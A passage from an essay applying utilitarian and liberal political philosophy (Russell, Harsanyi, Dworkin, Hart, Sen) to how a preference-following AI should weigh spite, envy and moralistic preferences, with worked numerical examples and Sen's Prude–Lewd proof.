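Russell concludes that a robot must also consider people other than its owner. One way is to maximise the sum of everybody's utilities. If Bob cares only about himself, his utility is just w_B, and the sum is:

U_A + U_B = w_A + (1 + C_AB) w_B

Suppose the man's caring factor for his ex-partner is −0.4, and humiliating her would lower her well-being by 10 and leave his unchanged. His utility would rise by 4 and hers would fall by 10, so the robot refuses. It would hurt her for his satisfaction alone only if his caring factor were below −1, which means he would give up a unit of his own well-being to take one from her.

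Milder ill will can still change the robot's decision when he has something else to gain. Suppose he wants help to keep the whole deposit on the flat they shared, which would benefit him by 7 and harm her by 10. If the robot counts only their own well-being, the total is 7 − 10 = −3, and it declines. But her loss also pleases him by 4. Adding that makes the total 7 + 4 − 10 = 1, so the robot helps him.

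A robot that treats everyone equally also has a commercial problem. In another of Russell's scenes, Harriet comes home hungry and asks for dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell thinks it will need some loyalty to its owner, perhaps depending on what she paid. But loyalty also magnifies the owner's ill will. If the robot counts Alice's utility L times and Bob's once, it maximises:

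L·U_A + U_B = L w_A + (1 + L·C_AB) w_B

If L is 10, Bob's weight turns negative when Alice's caring factor falls below −0.1. A grudge against Bob is then enough to make the robot hurt him, whereas Alice would have to hate him if the robot treated them equally.

A crowd has a similar effect. Suppose 100 onlookers each have a caring factor of −0.02 for Bob, so that he would have to lose 50 units for one of them to gain 1. If the robot counts everybody equally, his weight is:

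1 + 100 × (−0.02) = −1

If humiliating Bob lowers his well-being by 10 and gives each of 100 onlookers 0.2, the onlookers gain 20 in total, so the robot humiliates him. Fifty onlookers would gain as much as Bob loses, and with more than fifty, the robot hurts him. People who love Bob count on the other side. A mother with a caring factor of 0.5 loses 5, which offsets the gains of 25 onlookers. Whether the robot hurts Bob therefore depends on how many friends and enemies he has.

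### The dispute over a hated minority

A robot that maximises the sum of utilities is following a form of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being or satisfaction. J. J. C. Smart defended the theory and Bernard Williams attacked it in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). Williams remarked that even when a project does more harm than good, a strict utilitarian still has to count "the satisfactions of the destructive agent" in its favour.

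Williams also imagined a society in which most people are so prejudiced against a minority that they find even knowing it is there "very disagreeable". Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, quotes Williams's conclusion that a utilitarian calculation might well favour removing the minority, especially if it is small and the prejudice severe. Williams asked whether the prejudiced people's discomfort should count at all.

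The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism against such cases in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He accepted that if the Nazis' desire to be rid of the Jews had been strong enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, utilitarianism would have required satisfying it. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi's desire was that strong. He argued similarly that a sadist's victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, that the sadist can often find other pleasures or be cured, and that letting sadists have their way would have enormous side effects.

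Hare also had an explanation for why the theory's answer sounds monstrous. He imagined an archangel who knows all the facts, can work out the best action in every case, and is bringing up ordinary children. The children lack the time, information and self-control to do the same, so the archangel teaches them general principles that suit the situations they are likely to meet and that they will feel great repugnance at breaking. Hare thought our moral intuitions are principles of this kind, so our horror at a far-fetched case doesn't show that the theory is wrong about it.

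The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi thought that Hare had overlooked the size of the majority. Chang cites his essay *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988) for the point that a large enough majority can outweigh any amount of suffering, however mild each person's hatred. Suppose that expelling a minority would take 1,000 units of utility from each of its members and give 1 unit to each member of the majority. Expulsion would then increase total utility if the majority were more than 1,000 times as large as the minority. In a town of 50,000 people that wants to expel a family of five, the ratio is about 10,000 to 1.

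Chang adds that, given the ethnic hatreds we observe, such a ratio may not be far-fetched, particularly when there are few victims. He also objects that even if our intuitions may be unreliable in strange cases, Hare doesn't show that they are wrong in this one. Someone may think about it at leisure, with all the facts, and still refuse to count the hatred. The problem can also arise in ordinary cases. If a government is undecided about an immigration restriction, counting the satisfaction it would give to xenophobes could settle the matter, just as the man's dislike of his ex-partner settled who got the deposit.

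Hare later suggested that it is better to push institutions to discourage harmful desires and hope that people give them up. Chang replies that this makes the case against genocide depend on whether the haters can change, though most of us would oppose genocide even if they couldn't.

Part of Hare's defence would also apply to machines. Russell thinks that a machine with limited computing power may do more good by following moral rules than by calculating the best action each time. A robot that follows a rule against hurting people for others' pleasure would leave the family of five alone. But the more capable a machine is, the more it resembles Hare's archangel, who does calculate the best action in each case. A system with hundreds of millions of users will also encounter situations too rare for any one person to plan for. Hare's defence is therefore weakest for the most capable machines,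 which could also do the most harm.

### Harsanyi's filter

Harsanyi's own remedy, set out in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection, is to leave some preferences out of the sum. He excludes "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", which makes his proposal a preference filter, or what the political philosopher Robert Goodin calls an input filter. He argues that all our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, so no amount of goodwill towards you can oblige me to help you hurt somebody else out of spite.

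Harsanyi says that spiteful people remain members of the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality has no claim to be heard. A machine with the filter would still help the man find a job or a new flat, and would count his well-being as much as his ex-partner's.

In Russell's formula, the filter replaces every negative caring factor with zero. The 100 onlookers then have no effect, and Bob's weight goes back to 1. Russell agrees that designers can reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales" here. But reducing the weight of ill will isn't enough because, as Chang points out, a large enough crowd can still outweigh its victims if hatred counts for anything. If the machine counted ill will at a tenth of its strength, 100 onlookers could no longer make it hurt Bob, but 501 could.

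The filter also would not make a loyal robot safe. If the robot serves only Alice, changing her caring factor from −0.4 to zero makes the robot treat her as indifferent to Bob. It would stop hurting him for her amusement but would still hurt him whenever she gained something else by it. To protect Bob, the robot must also give weight to his well-being for his own sake.

An example from Sen shows why a machine might need information about where satisfaction comes from. In one version, the government taxes a rich person to help a poor one. In the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Sen stipulates that each person's utility is the same in both versions, so the totals are equal. A machine can rank the tax higher only if it has information besides the utilities, such as the fact that one of the gains comes from cruelty.

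The main objection is that the filter conflicts with another of Harsanyi's principles. He held that people's own wants are the only ultimate test of what is good or bad for them. He would correct those wants for ignorance and poor reasoning, but even after every correction, a sadist may still want the victim to suffer. By Harsanyi's test, satisfying that want would be good for the sadist, yet the filter gives it no weight.

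Sen and Williams conclude that Harsanyi's exclusion rests on a simple moral judgement, and that no formal property of the preferences can replace it. Presumably Harsanyi doesn't want to exclude every wish that conflicts with somebody else's, since that would rule out ordinary competition. He could instead exclude just the preferences that refer negatively to other people's preferences. But that would also exclude many moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy.

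Harsanyi could reply that one principle is about what is good for a person and the other is about what the rest of us should help that person get. We can accept that the man would benefit from seeing his ex-partner humiliated and still deny that this gives anyone a reason to arrange it. I think most defenders of the filter would have to say something like this.

The reply is consistent, but it means that satisfying preferences can't be a machine's only objective, because somebody must first judge which preferences it should help satisfy.

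The filter also conflicts with the Pareto principle, which Harsanyi used in deriving his sum and which says that an outcome everyone prefers should rank higher. Suppose two feuding neighbours each have a caring factor of −2 for the other, and a lawsuit would reduce each one's well-being by 1 unit. Each neighbour's utility would change by −1 + (−2)(−1) = +1, so both want the lawsuit. A machine with the filter counts only the loss of 1 unit each, so it ranks the lawsuit lower. Many people would approve of that ranking, but it overrides a preference that both neighbours share.

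### How common ill will is

How often the filter matters depends on how many people wish harm on others, and Buhler gathers evidence that some do. In various surveys, a substantial number of respondents agreed with statements such as "I have hurt people for my own enjoyment". Some internet users send flashing images to people with epilepsy to try to cause a seizure, which is hard to explain without a wish to hurt. Buhler separates such cases from behaviour that only looks sadistic. For example, a spectator at a bullfight may enjoy an impressive performance and merely lack empathy for the bull. Some standard questionnaires blur this distinction by including questions such as whether watching a fist fight is exciting.

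In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), the economists Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let participants spend some of their own money to destroy other participants' money, and most did. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh found that people destroyed more when their victims couldn't tell whether a person or chance was responsible.

Such choices can be used to measure spite. If a pound matters equally to both people, someone who gives up £1 to destroy £10 of a stranger's money gives the stranger's well-being a weight of −0.1 or lower. That is far from −1, the point past which one person's malice would outweigh the victim's interests, but 11 people who felt this way would together outweigh them. Destroying a stranger's winnings in a laboratory is also very different from wanting that person to be hurt, so the experiments are better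 evidence of mild spite than of cruelty.

Revenge is harder to classify. Buhler cites research in which people playing economic games took revenge on partners they knew they would never meet again, which suggests that deterrence wasn't their only motive. Harsanyi's filter excludes resentment, but a woman whose house has been burgled may resent the burglar and also have good reasons to want him caught. Russell suggests replacing revenge with a policy based on deterrence and prevention, which weighs the harm of punishing an offender against the benefit to everyone else. This policy would count the woman's wish to be safe but not her wish that the burglar suffer. An assistant following it could help the man report his ex-partner for stealing from him, but not help him humiliate her because he thinks she deserves it.

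A machine could also mistake an outburst for malice. Russell's example is a frustrated adult who slaps a stubborn ten-year-old and may regret it immediately. He thinks a robot should usually attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control.

### Envy, pride and what choices can't reveal

Russell believes that people wish others ill more often out of envy, resentment and pride than out of sadism. He retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a major flood. The farmer had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children. When Sachs said he must be terribly sad, the farmer replied that he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

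To include such feelings, Russell adds two numbers to Alice's utility. E measures her envy, or how much she minds Bob being better off than she is, and P measures her pride in being better off than him. Writing C for her caring factor:

U_A = w_A + C w_B − E(w_B − w_A) + P(w_A − w_B)

Collecting the terms gives:

U_A = (1 + E + P) w_A + (C − E − P) w_B

Envy and pride therefore reduce the weight Alice gives to Bob's well-being, just as malice does. They also increase the weight she gives to her own, so a robot that adds up utilities will favour her for being envious. If C and P are zero, E is 0.5 and Bob cares only about himself, the sum of their utilities is 1.5 w_A + 0.5 w_B. The robot then treats a benefit to Alice as worth three times the same benefit to Bob.

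Kindness can disadvantage a person in the same way. If Alice is selfish and Bob has a caring factor of 0.5 for her, the robot gives her well-being a weight of 1.5 and his a weight of 1. Russell thinks this is less unfair than it sounds, because Bob wants Alice to do well and would object if the robot took resources from her to give to him. Alice might be his newborn daughter, for example. That defence doesn't work when the robot favours Alice because she envies Bob, since Bob doesn't want to satisfy her envy.

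Harsanyi's filter would remove envy, and Russell considers removing pride as well but is wary of doing so. Both feelings are common and may be essential to self-esteem. People also want many things partly because others don't have them. Economists call these positional goods, and an Olympic medal is one example. A robot that ignored this part of the medal's value might offer a runner an identical one from a shop.

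The filter also needs to know how much of Alice's attitude to Bob is envy. Suppose she cares about him quite a lot, with C at 0.5, but also envies him, with E at 0.5 and P at 0. Her utility is 1.5 w_A + 0 w_B. Multiplying a utility by 1.5 doesn't change which option comes out best, so she makes exactly the same choices as someone who is completely selfish. The table compares her with several other people:

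| Person | C | E | P | Utility | Utility without malice, envy and pride |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 | w_A | w_A |
| Caring but envious | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 w_A | w_A + 0.5 w_B |
| Malicious | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | w_A − 0.5 w_B | w_A |
| Indifferent and envious | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 w_A − w_B | w_A |
| Caring but very envious | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 w_A − 1.25 w_B | w_A + 0.25 w_B |

The selfish person and the caring but envious one behave identically, although the filter should treat them differently. The other three also behave like one another, although one of them cares about Bob. A robot that sees only their choices can't tell what to remove. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar ambiguity in the choices of irrational people, but this one arises even if everyone is perfectly rational.

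Watching people in more varied situations would help a little. Russell describes his formula as somewhat oversimplified, and one simplification is that Alice's envy affects her even when Bob is worse off than she is. If people feel envy only when they are behind and pride only when they are ahead, the caring but envious Alice will help Bob while he is worse off and stop once he overtakes her, whereas a selfish Alice would never help him. But if C, E and P (her caring, envy and pride) are all 0.5, she will look selfish in both situations, because the robot has only two observations from which to work out three numbers.

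Russell also notes that people usually envy visible things, such as status and possessions, rather than well-being. Alice may envy Bob's car without seeing how hard he worked to buy it. A robot could therefore check whether she is less generous to Bob when his successes are visible. It could also ask her, though people don't always recognise their own envy or admit to it.

Another solution is for the robot to ignore everything Alice wants for Bob, good or bad. It can then maximise w_A + w_B without separating these feelings or knowing C, E or P. Dworkin proposed a wider exclusion of this kind, and Chang reports that Harsanyi later endorsed it. Under this rule, an assistant could protect the ex-partner without working out whether the man is malicious, envious or hurt. But it would also have to ignore a mother's wish for her son to be happy, and count only the value his happiness has for him.

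## Whether preferences about other people's private lives should count

A mother who wants her son to be happy may also want him to marry a woman and keep going to church. A filter for malicious preferences would not remove these wishes, because she bears him no malice. Her caring factor for her son is positive in Russell's formula, which has no term for her objection to how he lives.

Suppose the son's well-being will rise by 10 if he moves in with his boyfriend. His mother's caring factor is 0.2, so his happiness is worth 2 to her, but her disapproval costs her 4:

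Change in her utility = 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2

She can't outweigh him by herself, but if n relatives and churchgoers feel exactly as she does, the total change is 10 − 2n, which is negative once n reaches six. A machine that adds up everyone's utility would then try to keep the couple apart, although nobody wishes the son any harm.

Harsanyi might exclude some of this disapproval on other grounds. Chang explains that Harsanyi includes "personal" preferences in his sum but not "moral" ones. But Harsanyi treats special concern for family and friends as personal, so a mother's wish about her own son could easily be included.

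Her wish is harder to dismiss than that of the person tormenting an ex-partner. She may hold it as a religious conviction, live by it herself and still hold it after learning all the facts, so asking what she would want on reflection doesn't rule it out. Most of her town may also agree with her. Such majorities can include people who do the very thing they want banned. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin observed that most people in Britain and the United States seemed to want pornography heavily restricted, including many who used it.

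Mill's harm principle doesn't settle the question either, because the mother can say that her son's life causes her real pain. Dworkin points out that if "harm" includes distress, the principle permits a ban on almost anything, since whatever a democracy wants to ban upsets somebody. But the principle forbids ordinary laws such as building restrictions if "harm" means only injury and financial loss. The British committee whose 1979 report he was discussing refused to count distress at the mere thought of what others do, because counting it would leave no real individual liberty. That seems right, but a preference-following machine counts most other kinds of distress, so excluding this kind needs an argument.

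### Dworkin's distinction

Dworkin contrasts external preferences with personal ones, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities. Chang quotes Dworkin's example of a state law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might have a personal preference for the policy because it improves his own chances. He might also have an external preference for it because he has contempt for black people and dislikes seeing the races mix.

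The selfish reason counts and the other doesn't. This may seem odd, but counting a reason doesn't mean it decides the outcome. A black applicant's equally personal wish for a place counts too.

External preferences include moral disapproval of homosexuality or contraception. They also include some feelings of goodwill. Dworkin's category would cover the feelings of a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when white people do.

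Dworkin excludes all of them because they make a person's share depend on how others regard that person. He imagines a community in which many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. Suppose she and Tom both want the last place on a course, each with a strength of 10, and 20 admirers would each gain 0.5 from her success. The total in her favour is 20, the same as if her own preference counted double. Few people would accept a rule that explicitly gave her wishes double weight, and Dworkin argues that a rule that looks neutral but counts the admirers' wishes is no better. The son is in the opposite position to Sarah, because he has to overcome other people's opinion of him before his own wishes can succeed.

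A reader objected in The New York Review of Books in 1976 that Dworkin's argument would also discredit charity and social reform, which depend on people caring what happens to others. Dworkin replied that external preferences aren't bad in themselves, and that nobody could be a liberal without having some. He objected to treating their popularity as a reason for a policy. A welfare programme may be justified because it meets people's needs or because it is fair, and neither argument is weaker if most people oppose the programme.

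The mother can therefore argue with her son as much as she likes, and an assistant can help her put her case clearly. But the congregation's agreement doesn't make a bad argument better.

### Hart's objection

Dworkin had described counting external preferences as a form of double counting. One of his examples was a swimming pool that swimmers want for themselves and some non-swimmers want for the swimmers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in a 1979 essay, *Between Utility and Rights* (reprinted in Nino 1992, *Rights*), that he could not see what was being counted twice. The swimmer has one preference and the non-swimmer has another, and ignoring the non-swimmer's would be "undercounting", which treats people no more equally.

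Dworkin answers that preferences differ from votes. Someone who votes for Sarah has no vote left, so discarding that vote would be unfair to them. But someone who wants a flat with a strength of 10 and wants Sarah to succeed with a strength of 5 adds 15 to the total, while a neighbour who wants only a flat adds 10. If the wish about Sarah is ignored, the two people count equally.

This answers the complaint that the filter leaves Sarah's admirers with less than everyone else. It doesn't show that counting their wish would be unfair, because someone who loves both sailing and opera also adds more preferences to the total than someone who only wants a flat. Dworkin later treated "double counting" as a summary of his argument and didn't insist on the phrase.

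Dworkin and Hart also disagree about what a minority's defeat means. Dworkin thinks that a government fails to treat people as equals when it restricts their sexual lives because others disapprove. Hart replies that defeat may mean only that the minority is too small. Its members can go on arguing, as campaigners did in England, where Parliament relaxed the law on homosexuality in 1967 after several failed attempts at reform. Hart adds that a majority may think a minority is mistaken or sinful while recognising its members' equal worth, and may even act out of concern for them.

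Dworkin's response depends on the reason for the restriction. If there were good evidence that homosexuality led to violent crime, a claim he calls incredible, the justification to gay people for a ban would be that their interests had given way to everybody's safety. If the case for the ban depends on disapproval, the justification is that they must suffer because others find their lives disgusting.

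That is a good reply to people who are disgusted, but the mother isn't disgusted. Chang cites the legal scholar Larry Alexander, who notes that someone can believe heterosexuality is the only proper form of sexuality without thinking anyone is worth less. So contempt can't be what makes all such preferences objectionable.

Hart thought the complaint was simpler. People who can't worship as they wish, or have the relationships they want, have lost something that matters enormously, and comparing them with others adds little. A tyrant who banned one religion and then banned them all would remove the inequality but make things worse. Hart therefore wanted to protect certain liberties because of their importance, whatever kind of preference threatens them.

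Hart also found it strange that Dworkin's protection depends on prejudice. In Dworkin's scheme, people need a right to a particular liberty because external preferences are likely to defeat it, so Hart argued that people would have fewer rights as their society became more tolerant. Even if they would also need fewer, a designer can't rely on tolerance lasting and would do better to protect the son's choice before anybody threatens it.

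### Can a utilitarian count the Nazi's preference?

In the 1981 essay, Dworkin makes the more ambitious argument that a utilitarian can't consistently count certain preferences at all. Suppose a Nazi wants the preferences of Jews to count for less because of who they are. Under utilitarianism, everybody's preferences count equally, so an official who accepts it must regard the Nazi's view as false and try to defeat it. Dworkin argues that the official can't also have a duty to satisfy the Nazi's preference as energetically as any other.

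Ordinary tastes raise no such difficulty. A utilitarian can be neutral between people who like poetry and people who like push-pin, a simple game, because neither taste is a theory about whose preferences should count. The Nazi's preference does involve such a theory, so it conflicts with utilitarianism itself. Dworkin extends the argument to Sarah's admirers, and to people who think that some sexual lives are degrading and that those who lead them should therefore have less claim on society.

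If he is right, a machine that weighs everybody equally can't consistently count the congregation's disapproval of the son. But Chang sees no contradiction. A utilitarian can believe the Nazi is wrong, try to change his mind and still count his disappointment like any other. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell take this position about fairness. They reject it as an independent principle for judging laws, but they count people's "tastes for fairness" along with their other tastes.

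*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) makes a similar point by supposing that the Nazi wins. His system would then be justified because it best satisfied preferences, not because he was right about the Jews, so the procedure would undermine his claim to the truth even while giving him what he wanted. This argument frees the utilitarian from contradiction, but it doesn't protect the victims.

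Dworkin's argument also excludes too much. As Chang points out, it would disqualify any preference that comes from a rival political theory, including egalitarian ones such as John Rawls's theory of justice. Yet it would fail to exclude some preferences that ought to worry a utilitarian just as much. People may favour their own relatives or ethnic group without any theory about who deserves more, because they feel more sympathy for people like themselves.

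In Chang's view, the utilitarian is left in the awkward position of having to make some people's own lives worse to satisfy a doctrine they think is false, because the doctrine is popular. Chang compares such a utilitarian to a political pollster, who asks what others believe instead of working out what is true.

The comparison fits a preference-following AI uncomfortably well. If the AI estimates what the people around each user believe and adds up the results, it might help the son in one city and obstruct him in another, even though his relationship could be just as good for him in both. Someone who thinks local morality should prevail might accept this result, so it doesn't refute the system. But a designer who adopted the system to avoid taking sides would end up siding with whichever doctrine had more followers.

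### Goodin's laundry

A common response is to give up on preferences and protect people with rights instead. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, thinks this is premature and that we should first see whether we can clean up the "dirty" preferences. Sen's torture example showed that totals alone can't distinguish a decent gain from a cruel one. But knowing why someone wants something, as well as how strongly, may be enough to tell the cases apart.

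He justifies his input filters by looking at the practice of adding up preferences. Chang quotes his claim that choosing to make decisions this way "carries consequences for the kind of preferences that we can count". If we add up everybody's preferences because everybody matters equally, we already have a reason to exclude a wish that somebody should matter less.

This avoids Dworkin's claim of contradiction, and Chang uses similar reasoning to exclude favouritism that rests on no theory. An impartial observer who gives everyone equal concern would not let one person's unequal concern affect the result. Chang's argument still allows some people to end up better off than others. When the public loves music, for example, musicians benefit, but only as a side effect of listeners wanting to hear music.

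The philosopher Eric Rakowski objects that such a filter abandons the idea behind utilitarianism. Chang replies that this depends on which idea is meant. One defence of utilitarianism asks what self-interested people would choose if they didn't know their own desires or abilities. These people would have a reason to count external preferences, because they might turn out to have strong ones themselves. Another defence starts from equal concern for everyone and supports the filter.

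Goodin's argument therefore depends on the designer's reason for adding up preferences. Some developers do it because ratings are easy to collect, or because they don't want to choose values for other people. Neither reason implies that the mother's disapproval should have no weight. To justify the filter, they have to commit to equal concern, which is itself a value.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg supported a similar exclusion for a different reason. According to *External Preferences and Liberal Equality*, he would ignore moralistic preferences because laws based on them take away their victims' autonomy. That explanation fits the mother's case better. She may care about her son as much as anyone could, but she wants to make a decision that is his to make.

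### What a wide filter throws away

Dworkin's filter removes good wishes for other people along with bad ones. Often this loses nothing important. If a parent's wish for a son's happiness is removed, the son's happiness still counts for his own sake. But this is true only if the people who would benefit are also counted. According to Dworkin, voters are right to support foreign aid and conservation for later generations for reasons beyond their own interests. An AI that counted only its present users' personal preferences would give little weight to either cause.

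The filter can also distort decisions about a person's own life. Chang discusses people who consume little so that others can have more. Dworkin treated such a preference as "parasitic" on an external one and would not count it. Chang objects that a planner would then have a reason to push these people into consuming more. The planner would also have a reason to discourage environmentalists from recycling, because the moral satisfaction they get from it would not count.

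Kaplow and Shavell use the example of an opera singer who performs because she enjoys pleasing the audience. Suppose her fee is worth 50 to her, her enjoyment of the audience's pleasure is worth 30, and the effort is a burden of 60. She gains 20 by performing. If an assistant ignores the 30 because it depends on other people's enjoyment, it calculates a loss of 10 and advises her to cancel, which would leave both her and the audience worse off.

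Chang therefore revises Dworkin's rule so that people's moral and religious views count fully when they decide how to live themselves, but have no weight when they want to decide how others live. He quotes an economist's joke that nobody proposed leaving Catholics out of estimates of the demand for fish when they ate it out of duty. Under Chang's rule, an assistant should help the mother find a church that shares her beliefs or politely decline an invitation to her son's wedding, but it should give no weight to her wish that the wedding not take place.

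The revised rule still has to separate her life from his, and Dworkin doesn't say exactly what counts as a "good" that a person enjoys. Chang notes that if satisfaction about other people's conduct is such a good, every external preference becomes a personal one. Chang suggests Dworkin may have meant something narrower, such as a person's own sensory or physical experiences. But the mother could say that she only wants to sleep at night, and losing sleep is a physical experience, so a machine would also need to know why she is awake.

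Prejudice can also affect the sum indirectly, by causing financial losses for other people. In The New York Review of Books, Dworkin discusses the University of Texas Law School, which rejected a black applicant named Sweatt because state law allowed it to admit only white students. He imagines an admissions committee whose members aren't prejudiced themselves. They might still reason that law firms can't hire black lawyers without losing clients, and that former students will stop donating if the school admits a black applicant. Both financial losses could be real, but they would occur because the clients and donors are prejudiced.

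A machine trained to increase a school's income could reach the same conclusion without any data that mention race. Removing openly racist preferences from its inputs wouldn't prevent this. The machine would have to trace the lost income to its cause, which is much harder than reading a stated preference.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984). As Chang recounts, it held that a state couldn't take custody of a child from a divorced mother for marrying a man of another race. The Court accepted that private biases might be beyond the law's reach, but ruled that the law couldn't "give them effect".

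### A flat among people of one's own faith

Suppose Nora asks a housing assistant to find her a flat with neighbours of her own faith. She would make the same request whether she wants to walk to services with friends and have her children celebrate festivals with the family next door, or feels that people of other faiths don't belong there.

If she is choosing only where she will live, the difference may not matter much. The assistant can look for flats within walking distance of her place of worship and near the shops and schools she wants, without finding out any resident's religion. This gives her most of what she could reasonably want from the search, whatever her motives.

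A year later, the flat next door becomes vacant, and Nora asks the assistant to find a tenant of her faith. The landlord uses the same assistant to choose between two applicants. Paul shares the faith of most people in the building, and his preference for the flat has a strength of 8. Irene belongs to another faith, and her preference has a strength of 12 because the flat is close to her work.

The neighbours have different reasons for preferring Paul. Six would each gain 0.5 from his company on the way to services. Twelve wish both applicants well but would each be 0.5 happier for someone of their own faith. Four dislike Irene's faith and would each gain 1 from seeing her turned away. The table compares the results with no filter, with Harsanyi's original filter for hostile feelings, and with Dworkin's filter for all external preferences.

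| What the assistant adds up | No filter | Harsanyi's filter | Dworkin's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul's wish for the flat | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Company on the way to services | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Extra goodwill towards Paul | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Hostility towards Irene | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for Paul | 21 | 17 | 11 |
| Irene's wish for the flat | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Who gets it | Paul | Paul | Irene |

Harsanyi's filter removes all the hostility, but Irene still loses because of her neighbours' kindness to Paul. Under Dworkin's filter, she narrowly wins the flat. If the six neighbours valued Paul's company at a total of 5 instead of 3, he would win by 13 to 12 on personal preferences alone.

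Hart saw this danger in relying on the kind of preference involved. If Irene shouldn't lose a home because of her religion, she needs a rule against it. The rule would also stop the landlord from arguing that other tenants will leave if she moves in, and that he will lose rent. The Texas committee made the same argument about donations.

The table is also much tidier than the information an assistant would have. Nora might not know how much of her wish is about company and how much is about keeping others away. Dworkin discusses the same problem in objections to the public display of pornography. Some objectors condemn people who enjoy it, some want to protect their own experience of sex, and many have both motives. He thinks our words for motives aren't precise enough to separate the two, so collecting more information wouldn't solve the problem.

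He suggests looking instead at how much the restriction would harm the people it affects. When motives are mixed, a society may act on them if nobody suffers serious damage. For example, it could limit pornography shops to certain districts if customers had to travel no further than people shopping for stereo equipment, but it couldn't ban private use.

By this test, the assistant can help Nora search near her place of worship, because other people lose little if she lives there. It shouldn't help her keep Irene out, because losing a home is serious. American law makes a related distinction about race. Chang cites *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the Supreme Court barred states from enforcing private agreements that restricted property by race. Owners could still have preferences about who lived next door, but they couldn't use the courts to impose them.

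Even Nora's first search needs some care if an assistant offers it to everybody. One person who moves closer to a place of worship hardly affects anyone else. But if most of a city's tenants used the same search, the city could gradually divide by religion, even though each tenant only wanted a shorter walk. A developer applying Dworkin's test should therefore ask what damage the search does when thousands of people use it.

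## Sen's proof that unanimity can conflict with private choice

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that honouring wishes everybody shares can conflict with letting people decide their own private affairs. His result is surprising because such wishes seem to need no limit like the rule that nobody may lose a home because of their religion, which protects Irene from neighbours who outnumber her. If everyone affected, Irene included, prefers one outcome to another, it is hard to see whom an AI could wrong by choosing it.

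### Two readers and one book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, looked for a rule that takes everybody's ranking of the possible outcomes and ranks those outcomes for the group. He set three conditions:

- The rule must work whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It must obey the Pareto principle and rank higher any outcome that everyone prefers.
- At least two people must each have one private matter to decide. When two outcomes differ only in that matter, the rule follows that person's preference even if everybody else disagrees.

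Sen's example of a private matter is the colour of your walls. If you prefer pink to white, society should let you have pink, even if most people would rather see white. Sen's liberal condition protects just one such decision for each of two people, and most liberals would want to protect far more. He proved that no rule can meet even this condition together with the other two.

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's once-banned novel. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would like to read it, but would prefer that Prude read it, because Lewd enjoys the thought of Prude's shock.

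| Rank | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The rule now has to compare the outcomes two at a time:

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's decision, and he prefers nobody. So "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's decision, and he prefers to read it. So "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
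3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. By the Pareto principle, "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

Put together, the comparisons go round in a circle:

Lewd > nobody > Prude > Lewd

Every outcome has another ranked above it, so the rule can't pick a best one. A system that gives Lewd the book ignores a wish both men share. If it gives the book to Prude, he has to read something he would rather not, and if it throws the book away, it denies Lewd a choice that was his to make.

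The general proof works the same way. Suppose person 1 decides between outcomes x and y, and person 2 decides between z and w. Because the rule must cope with any rankings, we can choose ones that cause trouble:

- If both people decide between the same two outcomes, let them disagree. The rule can't follow both.
- If the pairs have one outcome in common, call it x, so that person 2 decides between x and w. Let person 1 rank x > y > w and person 2 rank y > w > x, and let everybody else prefer y to w. Person 1's right gives x > y, unanimity gives y > w, and person 2's right gives w > x.
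- If all four outcomes differ, let person 1 rank w > x > y > z and person 2 rank y > z > w > x, and let everybody else prefer w to x and y to z. The two rights give x > y and z > w, while unanimity gives y > z and w > x. The circle is x > y > z > w > x.

The book example is the case with one shared outcome, where x is nobody reading the book, y is Prude reading it and w is Lewd reading it. The proof doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels or how many other people there are. The science blog Mapping Ignorance describes a later generalisation by the philosopher Hun Chung, who proved that the conflict can still arise when people understand and describe the same events differently. Some theorists had hoped that allowing for these differences would soften the conflict.

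The conflict comes from the intrusive part of each ranking. Prude agrees to read the book only to stop Lewd from reading it, and Lewd gives it up only to make Prude squirm. If Prude cared only about his own reading, he would have no reason to take the book, and the two would no longer share a preference. A preference-following AI that has only their rankings can't detect these motives. It finds that all its users prefer one outcome to another, which looks like the best evidence it could have, but acting on it overrides a private choice.

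### Ignoring or limiting intrusive preferences

One way to avoid the conflict is to apply Dworkin's filter before checking for unanimity. Chang notes that the conflict disappears if the Pareto principle covers only personal preferences. In that case, Lewd wants to read the book and Prude doesn't, so Lewd gets it.

The drawback is that both men would prefer a different outcome. Kaplow and Shavell, who count tastes of every kind, generalize this objection. They argue that any principle that depends on anything besides how well off people are by their own judgment will sometimes leave everybody worse off, and conclude that such principles should have no weight.

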